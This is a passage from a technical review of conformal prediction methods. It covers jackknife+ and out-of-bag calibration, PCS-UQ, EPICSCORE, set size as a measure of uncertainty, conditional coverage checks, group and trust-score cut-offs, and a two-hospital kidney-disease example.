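The factor of two arises because the comparisons use different models. Suppose we compare every pair among the 101 examples (the 100 labelled ones and the new one), each time using a model trained without either of them, and say that the example with the higher score loses. If every comparison used the same model, the scores would have a single order, and only the ten highest could lose 91 or more. With different models, the results can be circular (A loses to B, B to C and C to A), so more than ten examples can lose that often. Any 20 examples have 190 comparisons among themselves, which is 9.5 losses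 each on average, and each can lose at most 81 more against the other 81 examples. They therefore average at most 90.5 losses and cannot all lose 91. So at most 19 of the 101 examples can lose that often, and the new one is equally likely to be any of the 101. Coverage is at least 1 − 19/101, or about 81%.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) states that the factor of two is unavoidable without further assumptions. In practice, leaving out one example usually changes a model so little that circular results are rare, and *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* says coverage should be close to the nominal level.

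Leaving out larger groups of examples reduces the number of models to train. Ten-fold cross-validation needs only ten, each trained on 90% of the data and used to score the 10% it left out. Romano and colleagues guarantee coverage of just under 80% for this version.

### Calibrating on out-of-bag predictions

A bootstrap ensemble already contains models that did not train on a given example. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) uses them in place of the leave-one-out models. For each labelled example, the method combines the predictions of the models for which that example was out-of-bag, then makes the same comparisons as the jackknife+. Once the ensemble is trained, the method requires no further model training. The guaranteed coverage is again 80% at a nominal 90%.

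Each example is out-of-bag for about 37% of the resamples, so with 100 resamples, about 37 models can score it. With only ten, about one example in 100 appears in every resample and has no out-of-bag model to score it.

Out-of-bag examples must be independent of the data used to train the models that score them. If the data contain ten recordings of each bird, a resample that leaves out one recording usually includes others of the same bird. The left-out recording's score is then too low, and so is the cut-off. Resampling by bird, so that all of a bird's recordings are included or left out together, avoids this.

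The table compares the methods for 10,000 labelled examples, 100 possible labels and 1,000 new inputs, at a nominal coverage of 90%.

| Method | Models to train | Data for each model | Guaranteed average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 1 | Often half | 90% |
| Full | 100,000 | All, plus the new input | 90% |
| Jackknife+ | 10,000 | All but one example | 80% |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10 | 90% | Just under 80% |
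| Out-of-bag, 100 resamples | 100 | A resample with about 63% of the distinct rows | 80% |

### How PCS-UQ builds its sets

PCS-UQ combines out-of-bag calibration with a check that the model predicts well. For label sets with a nominal coverage of 90%, the steps are:

1. Split the data once, train several kinds of model on one part, and keep the kind that predicts best on the other part.
2. Draw 1,000 bootstrap resamples of all the data, and train the chosen kind of model on each.
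3. For each labelled example, average the label probabilities from the models for which it was out-of-bag.
4. Calculate the cumulative score of the example's true label from the averaged probabilities.
5. Take the score that 90% of the examples do not exceed as the cut-off.
6. For a new input, average the probabilities from all the models, and add labels from most to least probable until their total reaches the cut-off.

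The method allows several kinds of model in step 2, but Agarwal and colleagues kept only one because this gave the narrowest intervals in their pilot tests. The models in each ensemble therefore disagree only because of the resampling and randomness in training. The paper used 1,000 resamples on tabular data, although in its regression tests the results stabilised after about 100.

PCS-UQ's label sets were tested on six tabular data sets, with 1,000 to 30,000 rows and 10 to 355 labels. The candidate models were logistic regression, two kinds of boosted trees, random forests and a small neural network. The comparison methods were three kinds of split conformal sets, all built on random forests, the model that gave them the smallest average sets on the test data. All the methods reached 90% coverage, and PCS-UQ gave the smallest sets on five of the six data sets. Its median reduction in set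 size was 34% relative to the cumulative score, 23% relative to the regularised score and 29% relative to sets with the same number of labels for every input.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a harder test on three image data sets, using a ResNet-18 network and 100 bootstrap resamples. They also tried their two substitutes for retraining that need less computation, dropout and weight noise. For each, they trained a single network, averaged the predictions of 1,000 altered copies and calibrated on held-out data.

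| Method | Average labels, CIFAR-100 | Minutes, CIFAR-100 | Set size relative to cumulative score, Caltech Birds | Same, ImageNet-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative score | 6.8 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Regularised score | 6.5 | 2 | 77% | 78% |
| Same number of labels for every image | 8.5 | 2 | 106% | 90% |
| PCS-UQ, 100 networks | 3.7 | 350 | 50% | 61% |
| PCS-UQ, one network with dropout | 4.4 | 4 | 59% | 68% |
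| PCS-UQ, one network with weight noise | 4.2 | 3 | 57% | 67% |

All the methods reached the 90% coverage target. On CIFAR-100, the full method's prediction sets contained little more than half as many labels as the cumulative score's, but it took 175 times as long. Agarwal and colleagues report that it reduced set size by an average of 26% across the three data sets. Their table implies reductions of 21% to 43% even against the best comparison method on each data set.

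### Where the smaller sets come from

PCS-UQ differs from the comparison methods in several ways. It needs no separate calibration data, so its models can learn from more examples. On the tabular data, it can also choose a different kind of model for each data set, while the comparison methods always use random forests. If boosted trees predict better on one data set, PCS-UQ's smaller prediction sets there may have little to do with resampling. PCS-UQ also averages many models, which usually improves the probabilities.

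The lower-compute versions help separate these effects on images. They train one network of the same type as the comparison methods and also set data aside for calibration, so their advantage comes mainly from averaging the altered copies. On CIFAR-100, the full method saved 3.1 labels compared with the cumulative score, and the version with weight noise saved 2.6, so most of the gain there needs neither extra training data nor retraining. Agarwal and colleagues did not test a split conformal method applied to a few networks trained with different seeds, which would be a useful comparison.

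In regression, PCS-UQ was compared with another out-of-bag method, the jackknife+-after-bootstrap. PCS-UQ's intervals were 10% to 20% narrower than those of split conformal methods on average, but only 5% narrower than those of the jackknife+-after-bootstrap. That 5% may come partly from model choice, because the jackknife+-after-bootstrap used XGBoost on every data set. It was left out of the classification tests because no software for it was found.

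There is no proof that the version of PCS-UQ that Agarwal and colleagues tested reaches 90% coverage. The method uses the same data to choose the model and set the cut-off, which can make the scores look too good. It also scores each labelled example with about 37% of the models but each new input with all of them. The larger average is usually more accurate, so this difference should make coverage too high rather than too low, but that is not guaranteed. Agarwal and colleagues prove coverage for a modified version that reserves a separate calibration set for the final adjustment. This version is a form of split conformal prediction, so it needs held-out data, which out-of-bag calibration avoids.

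### Scores that include the ensemble's spread

PCS-UQ uses the spread of the ensemble more directly in regression than in classification. For a numerical outcome, it takes the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the models' predictions and stretches it around the median by a common factor, chosen so that 90% of out-of-bag outcomes fall inside. The interval is therefore wider where the models disagree more. With a factor of 3 and a median of 50, for example, percentiles of 48 and 52 give an interval of 44 to 56, while percentiles of 40 and 60 give an interval of 20 to 80.

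But disagreement does not measure the noise in the outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues mention a later method, CLEAR, that combines PCS-UQ with quantile regression so that its intervals reflect both disagreement and noise.

Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, propose EPICSCORE, a more general method that can modify any conformal score. It splits the calibration data into two parts and fits a Bayesian model to the first, estimating how the scores are distributed for each kind of input and how uncertain that estimate is. The new score is the probability, under this model, that an input of the same kind has a score no higher than the one observed. The method then uses the second part to set the cut-off for the new scores in the usual way.

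For example, suppose the model predicts normally distributed scores with a mean of 1 for two inputs. The standard deviation is 0.3 for an input similar to many calibration examples and 0.8 for an unusual one. If the cut-off for the new score is 0.90, the familiar input can have original scores up to 1.38 and the unusual one up to 2.03, so the unusual input gets a wider interval.

The 90% guarantee still holds on average, even if the Bayesian model is wrong. Cabezas and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for each individual input as the calibration data grow, provided the model's predicted distribution of scores converges to the true one.

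EPICSCORE is simpler in classification. It ranks the labels by the original classifier's probabilities, then adds up, in that order, the probabilities averaged over the Bayesian model. The two members of the earlier ensemble give wren, robin and thrush probabilities of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.15, 0.35). If the first member is the original classifier, its cumulative scores are 0.70, 0.95 and 1.00, and averaging changes them to 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00. At a cut-off of 0.93, the prediction set grows from {wren} to {wren, robin}.

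This score is almost the same as the one PCS-UQ uses for classification, and both depend on disagreement between members only through the average. If both members had given probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the new scores would have been identical. Methods that require coverage under every member, such as Bernoulli prediction sets, use more of the spread among members, and the same kind of calibration can correct their average coverage.

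Cabezas and colleagues ran their main experiments on regression, using 13 data sets with 50 random splits of each. They compared methods by an interval score, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missed outcomes, so lower is better. A version of their method that used a neural network with dropout as the Bayesian model was among the best on 12 of the 13 data sets. The table gives the scores for four data sets when the basic model was also a neural network.

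| Data set | Same width for every input | Width set by groups of similar variance | EPICSCORE with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 7.57 | 5.71 | 5.55 |
| Medical spending | 109.8 | 79.2 | 75.1 |
| Superconductors | 68.2 | 58.1 | 53.4 |
| Wave farms | 1.62 | 1.29 | 1.28 |

Grouping inputs by their estimated variance gave most of the improvement on all four. Much of the advantage over constant-width intervals may therefore come simply from adapting the width to each input, and less of it from modelling sampling uncertainty.

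The evidence for classification is more limited. Cabezas and colleagues applied a network trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100 images. EPICSCORE gave larger sets for unusual images and scored 33% better on a measure of how even coverage is across sets of different sizes.

### Does the size of a set show sampling uncertainty?

Many users read a large conformal set as a sign that the classifier is uncertain, but researchers disagree about what kind of uncertainty it shows. Cabezas and colleagues argue that standard scores mainly capture label randomness. In split calibration, the set for an input depends only on the classifier's probabilities for that input and a cut-off shared by all inputs. So, like a plug-in set, it does not reflect how many similar training recordings those probabilities are based on.

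*Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument and compares set sizes with other measures of uncertainty. The classifier sorted images of galaxies into three types. Astronomers often disagree about the type, so the researchers collected about five labels per image. They drew 100 labels for each image from these votes, calibrated once with each draw, and combined the resulting sets.

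On the test images, set size had a correlation of 0.30 with disagreement among the astronomers and 0.15 with the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network. One would expect the first correlation to be larger if set size mainly reflected label randomness, but both are weak. With only about 157 test images, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.08. The Bayesian measure also includes label randomness, so it does not isolate sampling uncertainty. Several astronomers chose the same type whenever they were unsure, which made their votes look more certain than the astronomers were. Walls and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Hagos and Lundström that found weak or very weak correlations between set size and human disagreement on several data sets. Set size is therefore a poor measure even of label randomness.

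Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, arguing that conformal results reflect label randomness, errors in the trained model and limited calibration data together, without separating them. Sampling uncertainty affects the average set size, because a poorly trained classifier needs a more generous cut-off, but it does not necessarily affect how set size differs between inputs.

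The size of a prediction set doesn't show how close the excluded labels came to being included. Each label has a p-value, the share of scores, counting the label's own, that are at least as high as its score. A 95% set contains the labels with p-values above 0.05. Two photographs can therefore both have sets with one label, even though the runner-up has a p-value of 0.04 for one and 0.001 for the other.

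In one test, Chau and colleagues used a network trained on CIFAR-10 to tell familiar images from CIFAR-100 images, which it had not been trained on. When they measured uncertainty with a summary of all the p-values, a random unfamiliar image had a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one 86% of the time. When they used the size of 99% sets instead, the figure was 83%. The size of 90% sets gave exactly 50%, no better than guessing, because every set had one label. But the p-values are not always better than the classifier's own probabilities, because with the cumulative score and two related ones, the highest probability was better than all their summaries at picking out likely mistakes.

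Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, study how much the average set shrinks when the classifier gets additional features. If the classifier uses the true probabilities, the reduction is closely related to how much information the features give about the label. With a real classifier, the reduction also depends on the classifier's errors and the limited calibration data. A new feature, such as a photograph of the singing bird, may therefore shrink the sets because it reduces label randomness or because the classifier that uses it is better trained.

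### The difference between full and split sets

Zargarbashi and colleagues find a clearer sign of sampling uncertainty in the difference between full and split conformal sets. They start from a trained classifier and use the threshold rule, which includes a label in the set if its margin (its probability minus the cut-off) is zero or more. They leave the classifier unchanged for split sets, but for full sets they train it further on the calibration data and the new input paired with the candidate label.

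They divide the change in a label's margin into an effect of the calibration data and an effect of the new input. For example, if robin has a probability of 0.12 for a new recording and the cut-off is 0.20, its split margin is −0.08.

- **Adaptation.** Training on the calibration data alone changes the probability to 0.10 and the cut-off to 0.25. The margin falls by 0.07, to −0.15. This usually makes the sets smaller, because the classifier has improved.
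- **Formability.** Adding the new recording labelled "robin" raises the probability of robin to 0.34 and the cut-off to 0.27. The margin rises by 0.22, to 0.07, and robin enters the set.

The increase in robin's own probability, from 0.10 to 0.34, is called formability. If the calibration data contained many similar recordings of wrens, one more recording labelled "robin" might raise the probability only to 0.12, and robin would stay out of the set. These prediction sets are therefore larger where the calibration data contain few similar examples.

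For a Bayesian classifier, formability is an exact measure of the spread. Adding an example with a given label gives more weight to the models that had assigned that label a high probability. The label's average probability then rises by the variance of its probability across the models, divided by its average. The two-member ensemble, with equal weights at first, shows this:

| Label | First member | Second member | Average | Average after adding the recording with this label | Formability |
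|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.617 | 0.017 |
| Robin | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.200 | 0.213 | 0.013 |
| Thrush | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.200 | 0.313 | 0.113 |

Robin and thrush have the same average probability, but the members disagree much more about thrush, so its formability is nine times as large. If the members agreed completely, formability would be zero.

Formability shrinks as data accumulate. For the coin with a uniform prior, the predicted probability of heads is 0.75 after eight heads in ten tosses, and one more head raises it by 1.9 percentage points. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, one more head raises it by 0.02 points.

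Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs and on CoraML, a network of linked documents. Because retraining takes so much compute, they used only 300 to 400 test inputs. Full sets were larger than split sets when data were scarce or the inputs had many features. With more training data, more calibration data or fewer features, the difference shrank until full sets became smaller, approaching the size that adaptation alone would give. This runs against the usual advice that full conformal prediction is most useful when labels are scarce. With few labels, the classifier may be so easy to change that wrong labels get into the sets, even though it trains on more data than in the split method.

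The difference in size is still a crude measure for a single input, because it mixes adaptation with formability and changes only when a whole label enters or leaves the set. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore multiply each label's formability by its average probability, which estimates the variance directly. On images and graphs, this was often about as good at detecting wrong predictions as the best existing methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, but it was less successful at detecting unfamiliar inputs. For language models they could compute only a rough approximation, with a single small training step per candidate answer, and they consider the right measure for these models an open question.

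The relationship is exact for Bayesian classifiers and approximate for ordinarily trained ones. The formula can also be used in reverse. If the members of an ensemble approximate the Bayesian distribution well, their variance gives the formability of every label without retraining, as in the table.

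## Checking coverage for groups, single inputs and new populations

Conformal calibration brings average coverage up to the nominal level, but coverage can still differ widely between groups. Suppose 80% of new bird recordings come from a forest and 20% from a marsh. If sets with a nominal coverage of 90% contain the right species for 95% of the forest recordings and 70% of the marsh recordings, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, despite the shortfall in the marsh. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25.

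The threshold rule can produce the 95% and 70% even from the true probabilities, because it covers noisy recordings less often. Estimation error adds to the difference when one group has fewer training examples. In simple models, the coverage lost to this error is inversely proportional to the number of examples. If the marsh has a quarter as many training recordings as the forest, and plug-in sets lose 1 point of coverage in the forest, they lose about 4 in the marsh. A single conformal cut-off adds about the average loss, 1.6 points, to both groups, which leaves the forest at 90.6% and the marsh at 87.6%. A gap of 25 points needs a further cause, such as a pattern the model learned in the forest that does not hold in the marsh.

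### Coverage by class and by known group

The user can find such differences by counting covered labels separately in each group of test examples. The table gives the margin of error (half the width of a 95% interval) when the true coverage is 90%.

| Test examples in the group | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.1 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 2.9 points |

Checking many groups at once also produces false alarms. If 100 classes each have a true coverage of 90% and 50 test examples, the lowest measured coverage will typically be about 78%.

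Checking coverage by class needs no information beyond the labels. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) trained boosted trees to separate spam from ordinary email, using eight random splits of the data into 2,602 messages for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Prediction sets with a nominal coverage of 95% missed the true label for 5.8% of all messages, 3.6% of ordinary email and 9.1% of spam. Each test set held about 390 spam messages, so the margin of error was about 2.2 percentage points, and the miss rate for spam was above 5% in all eight splits.

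The probabilities can be correct even when coverage for one class is low. If a clear recording has a 95% chance of being a wren, the best set is {wren}, which never covers the few robins among such recordings. Checking coverage by class still matters when missing a particular class is harmful, as with stomach cancer.

Known groups are defined by features such as age, region or recording site. Vovk split the same messages by how many dollar signs they contained. About three quarters had few dollar signs, and the prediction sets missed the true label for 6.7% of these, compared with 2.9% of the rest. Each test set had about 760 messages in the first group and 240 in the second, so the margins of error are 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points.

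### Coverage by set size

If coverage were exactly 90% at every input, it would also be 90% among inputs with one-label sets, two-label sets, and so on. Angelopoulos and colleagues checked this on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows their results for calibrated cumulative sets from a ResNet152, with margins calculated from the counts.

| Labels in the set | Photographs | Coverage | Margin of error |
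|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 11,627 | 88% | 0.6 points |
| 2 to 3 | 3,687 | 91% | 0.9 points |
| 4 to 6 | 1,239 | 91% | 1.6 points |
| 7 to 10 | 688 | 93% | 1.9 points |
| 11 to 100 | 2,207 | 94% | 1.0 point |
| 101 to 1,000 | 552 | 97% | 1.4 points |

Overall coverage is 90%, but the sets cover slightly too little on easy photographs and too much on hard ones. The penalty that shortens the sets can reverse this. With a penalty of 0.1 for each position below the fifth, sets of 7 to 10 labels covered only 71% of their 1,436 photographs. With a penalty of 0.001, coverage stayed between 88% and 93% in every size group. Choosing the penalty to even out these rates reduced the largest deviation from 90% in any size group from 7.0 to 4.1 percentage points for the ResNet152, and also reduced it for the other eight networks.

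Angelopoulos and colleagues also question whether exactly 90% coverage at every input is a good goal. If a photograph leaves no doubt about its label, a perfect classifier could meet that goal only by returning the correct label 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. For such inputs, coverage above 90% with a single label is better.

### Coverage by confidence, and a search for weak spots

For the last of the four checks, the user sorts the test inputs by the classifier's top probability, splits them into equal groups and measures coverage in each. With 10,000 test examples and ten groups, each group has 1,000 examples, and its measured coverage has a margin of error of 1.9 points. Low coverage in the most confident group is a sign of overconfidence that a single cut-off has not corrected.

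Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, grouped images by confidence and by the rank of the true label among the network's predictions. Among images that the network got wrong, coverage fell as confidence rose. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rank depends on the true label. For the clear recordings, the ideal set {wren} has 95% coverage, but it covers every recording whose true label ranks first and none of the others. A fair check groups inputs using only information available before the label is known.

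All these checks depend on choosing the right groups. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, instead train a second classifier to find the weak spots:

1. For each test example, record whether the set contained the true label.
2. Divide the test examples into five parts. Train the second classifier on four of them to predict, from the features, whether a set contains the true label.
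3. Use it to sort the inputs in the remaining part into those with predicted coverage above 90% and those below. Repeat for each part.
4. In the first pile, take the measured coverage minus 90%. In the second, take 90% minus the measured coverage. Average the two, weighted by the size of the piles.

For the forest and the marsh, a second classifier that separates them perfectly gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points, which is the average distance between the coverage at an input and the nominal level. A worse classifier gives a smaller number on average, so the result is a lower bound on that distance.

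Braun and colleagues tested this in a simulated regression problem with eight features, only one of which determined how noisy the outcome was. Conformal intervals of constant width covered too little where the noise was high, and the true average deviation in coverage was 9.8 points. With 1,500 test points, the second classifier estimated this deviation at 9.1 points. Grouping the inputs by similarity across all eight features gave an estimate of only 1.6 points, barely above the 1.4 it gave for ideal intervals that cover 90% everywhere. Checking by set size detected no deviation because all the intervals were equally wide.

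Another common measure, worst-slab coverage, searches many slices of the feature space for the one with the lowest coverage. It was 74% for the constant-width intervals and only 79% for the ideal ones, because a search for the worst slice always favors slices where coverage is low partly by chance. Braun and colleagues recommend gradient-boosted trees (LightGBM) as the second classifier, because they train quickly and detected about twice as much of the deviation as grouping did on eight real data sets. The second classifier's prediction can also be shown with the set, so that a user in the marsh sees 70% instead of 90%.

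### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

A guarantee for each input would be better than searching for failures afterwards. But Vovk, building on a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can give one from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

Suppose a method covers the true label with probability at least 90% at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Then at any input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, as every recording does if its features vary continuously, the method's set must contain each possible label with probability at least 90%. With 1,000 possible labels, the sets must therefore have at least 900 labels on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that this holds for every such distribution, including very easy ones.

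The reason is that exactly the same recording never occurs twice, so the data cannot rule out an exception for a particular recording. Suppose a user has 1,000 labelled recordings and a new one that is clearly a wren. Now imagine a second world that differs only in a tiny region around the new recording, where every bird is a thrush. If one recording in a million falls in that region, there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 labelled recordings does, and the data look the same in both worlds. The method has to include thrush at least 90% of the time in the second world, so it has to include thrush almost as often in the first. Because the region can be made as small as we like, the rate in the first world must also be at least 90%. The same argument works for every other label.

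A useless method does meet the requirement. It returns all the labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

The theorem still allows reliable coverage at single inputs in several cases. When inputs repeat exactly, such as answers to a questionnaire with few possible responses, each distinct input can have its own calibration data. If label probabilities change smoothly from one input to the next, examples near an input are informative about it, and the coverage of some methods approaches 90% at each input as the data grow.

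Weakening the guarantee slightly does not help much. Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Sets with 99% average coverage provide at least 90% coverage in each such group, because even if all the misses fell in one group, they would make up at most a tenth of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method without assumptions can do substantially better than this crude approach, which makes the sets much larger. In the 2026 ImageNet comparison, moving from 90% to 99% raised the average size of the cumulative sets from 1.6 to 39 labels. The guarantee is hard to meet because it includes groups nobody would think of, such as one made up of exactly the inputs whose sets miss the true label.

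### Separate cut-offs for classes and groups

A guarantee for each group is practical if the user names the groups in advance, because each group can have its own cut-off, as each label can. In Vovk's spam experiment, separate cut-offs for the two classes changed the miss rate from 3.6% to 5.1% for ordinary email and from 9.1% to 5.2% for spam. The average set grew only from 0.995 to 1.008 labels.

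Because each cut-off then rests on less calibration data, Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100 examples.

Separate cut-offs require groups that do not overlap. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists alternatives, including one that handles overlapping groups. The user chooses a list of functions of the input, and the coverage error multiplied by each function must average zero. A function that equals 1 in the marsh and 0 elsewhere gives 90% coverage in the marsh, and another can do the same for recordings made at night. Longer lists can push coverage further above the target. In the version that Kaur and colleagues use, a group's coverage can exceed 90% by up to the number of functions divided by the expected number of calibration examples in the group. With 12 functions, that is 24 points for 50 examples and 2.4 points for 500.

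### Cut-offs that depend on a trust score

Kaur and colleagues let the cut-off vary with the classifier's confidence and a trust score, both of which can be computed for any input. The trust score is the distance to the nearest training example from any class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. If the nearest wren is 10 units away and the nearest robin is 5, a prediction of wren has a trust score of 0.5, which suggests that the classifier may be wrong. The method fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores, so that inputs with high confidence and low trust can get a looser cut-off.

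The table compares this with using one cut-off for all images, at a nominal coverage of 90%. The gap is how far coverage is from 90%, averaged over groups formed by confidence and trust score. Places365 contains photographs of scenes, and in the unbalanced versions some categories have far fewer images than others.

| Data set | Average labels, one cut-off | Average labels, trust-score cut-offs | Gap, one cut-off | Gap, trust-score cut-offs |
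|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4.3 | 22.4 | 6.4 points | 4.4 points |
| ImageNet, unbalanced | 50.4 | 58.6 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Places365 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 5.8 points | 4.4 points |
| Places365, unbalanced | 43.5 | 37.1 | 5.6 points | 1.7 points |

Kaur and colleagues say that the improvement does not make the prediction sets significantly larger. That is fair for three of the data sets, but on ImageNet the prediction sets became five times as large to close the gap by 2 points. Simply giving each group its own cut-off did better on Places365, with 12.8 labels per set and a gap of 2.4 points. The gap in coverage by class changed little, falling from 7.2 to 6.0 points on ImageNet and rising from 5.3 to 5.7 on the unbalanced version of Places365.

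Another test of the method used photographs of 114 skin conditions from people with six skin types. A single cut-off gave an average of 27.3 labels per set and 86% coverage in the worst-covered skin-type group. Separate cut-offs by skin type gave 27.5 labels and also 86%. The trust-score method, which did not use the skin types, gave 30.2 labels and 87%. Each worst-group figure has a standard error of 1 point, so the methods are practically tied on worst-group coverage. Separate cut-offs guarantee each group 90% coverage on average, so their 86% probably reflects small groups. If each group's measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 points, the lowest of six will typically be near 86% even when all are truly at 90%.

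### Local calibration from the leaves of boosted trees

Boosted trees already sort inputs into groups, and *LoBoost* (Santos, Coscrato and colleagues, 2026) uses these groups to calibrate intervals for numerical outcomes. Two inputs belong to the same group if they land in the same leaf in each of the first k trees. The method keeps splitting a group by the next tree while the group has at least 50 calibration examples or 0.5% of all calibration examples, whichever is larger. It then merges groups that are too small with similar ones and gives each final group its own cut-off. The boosted model needs no retraining.

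Santos and colleagues compared this with a single cut-off on 11 data sets, using 50 random splits of each and a nominal coverage of 90%. Average coverage was between 90.0% and 91.5%. Worst-slab coverage here is the lowest coverage in any slice with at least 20% of the test data. A lower interval score is better.

| Data set | Worst-slab coverage, one cut-off | Worst-slab coverage, LoBoost | Interval score, one cut-off | Interval score, LoBoost |
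|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 65.7% | 82.6% | 96.1 | 73.7 |
| Wave farms | 77.0% | 86.8% | 104,541 | 78,182 |
| Superconductors | 74.7% | 78.8% | 50.0 | 46.2 |
| Airfoil noise | 69.4% | 69.6% | 11.15 | 11.08 |

Worst-slab coverage was higher on all 11 data sets but always below 90%. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from the search for the worst slab, especially on the airfoil data, where the test sets had only about 225 rows. The interval score was significantly better on seven data sets according to the confidence intervals, although the number given in the paper's text is eight, and it was worse on two. Other methods that adapt to the input often did better still. LoCART, which fits a separate tree to the calibration errors, had a significantly better (lower) score on five data sets and tied on the other six.

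The weakness is that boosting forms the groups by splitting on features that help predict the outcome, and these may not be the features that determine how large the errors are. In a simulation where one feature determined the average outcome and another determined the noise, the noise feature accounted for less than 1% of the trees' total feature importance, and LoBoost did only modestly better than a single cut-off.

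The guarantee is also weaker than for groups fixed in advance, because the method forms the groups from the calibration inputs. With 50 calibration examples in a group, the theoretical bound allows coverage to be off by 23 percentage points even if the errors have the same distribution throughout the group. The experiments were only on regression, so the size of the benefit for label sets from a boosted classifier is unknown.

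### A second hospital

Calibrating on one population does not guarantee coverage in another. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) built five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease, using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India: 279 for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing. Eniolade then tested the classifiers' conformal sets, which had a nominal coverage of 90%, on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

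| Model | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Average labels, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 22.7% | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 0.94 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 0.99 |

The margin of error for the Boston figures is about 8 points, too small for chance to explain the drop in coverage. Logistic regression gave every Boston patient exactly one label, and its coverage of 23.7% equals the share of patients who had kidney disease. Predicting the disease for everyone would give the same coverage.

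The disease rate in Boston differed from Vellore's 62.5%. Seven of the 24 features were missing in Boston, and Eniolade filled them with typical Vellore values. The Boston labels came from a formula based on a blood test, not from a recorded diagnosis. The missing features and other differences between the hospitals must account for most of the lost coverage, because the change in disease rate can explain little of it. The naive Bayes prediction sets left out the true label for only one of the 61 Vellore test patients. If patients with and without the disease had looked the same in both hospitals, a different mix of the two would have left measured coverage at 95% or more. Eniolade presents the Boston data, a public sample meant for software development, as a stress test and not as an estimate of clinical performance.

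The average number of labels per set was an unreliable warning. XGBoost returned an empty set for about half the Boston patients, which would have alerted a careful user, but logistic regression returned one confident label for every patient.

### The 80% at the first hospital

Eniolade attributes logistic regression's low coverage in Vellore to its poorly calibrated probabilities. But the conformal guarantee holds however poor the probabilities are, and the 60 calibration patients were not used to train the model. Poor probabilities should make the sets larger, and logistic regression did have the largest sets, averaging 1.07 labels.

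The sample sizes are a simpler explanation, and they make an 80% result for one model in five unsurprising. With 60 calibration patients, the cut-off is the 55th smallest score, and true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Testing on 61 patients adds random error of the same size, so measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. The sets covered 49 of the 61 patients, and a valid method would cover 49 or fewer about 6% of the time. With five models, the chance that at least one does so would be about 28% if their results were independent, and it is somewhat lower here because they share the same patients.

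The procedure may also contain an error. Eniolade describes the score as one minus the probability of the most likely class, but the guarantee requires the probability of the true class. This may be a mistake in the description, because MAPIE, the software library he used, defines the score with the true class. With 500 patients in each of the two sets, the standard deviation of coverage would have been 1.9 points, and coverage of 80% would have been clear evidence of a fault.

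### Reweighting the calibration data

If the mix of inputs has changed but each input's label probabilities have not, the old calibration data can still be used with reweighting. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration recordings come from the forest and 20 from the marsh, but a new user records equally often in both. With the coverage rates from the start of this section, the new user's average coverage would be 82.5% without reweighting. Reweighting gives each forest recording a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each marsh recording a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The user then adds up the weights in order of increasing calibration score. The cut-off is the score at which the running total reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the new input's weight.

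Weighting the recordings restores 90% coverage on average over the new mix, though coverage may still be lower in the marsh than in the forest. It also makes the cut-off less precise, because a few heavily weighted recordings now determine it. The 100 weighted recordings give about as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones.

The weights are rarely known and have to be estimated from the inputs of both populations. *Propensity-sliced conformal prediction for conditional randomized trials and observational studies* (2024) cites a 2023 proof that, without further assumptions, any set with guaranteed coverage under such a change is too wide to be useful. The new population might be concentrated where there are hardly any calibration examples, and weighting cannot make up for that shortage.

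If only the label frequencies have changed, the user can weight by label instead. With a separate cut-off for each class, no weighting is needed, because sets that cover each class 90% of the time also cover any mix of those classes 90% of the time. Neither method would have worked for the kidney models, because the records themselves differed between the hospitals.

### Recalibrating on new labels

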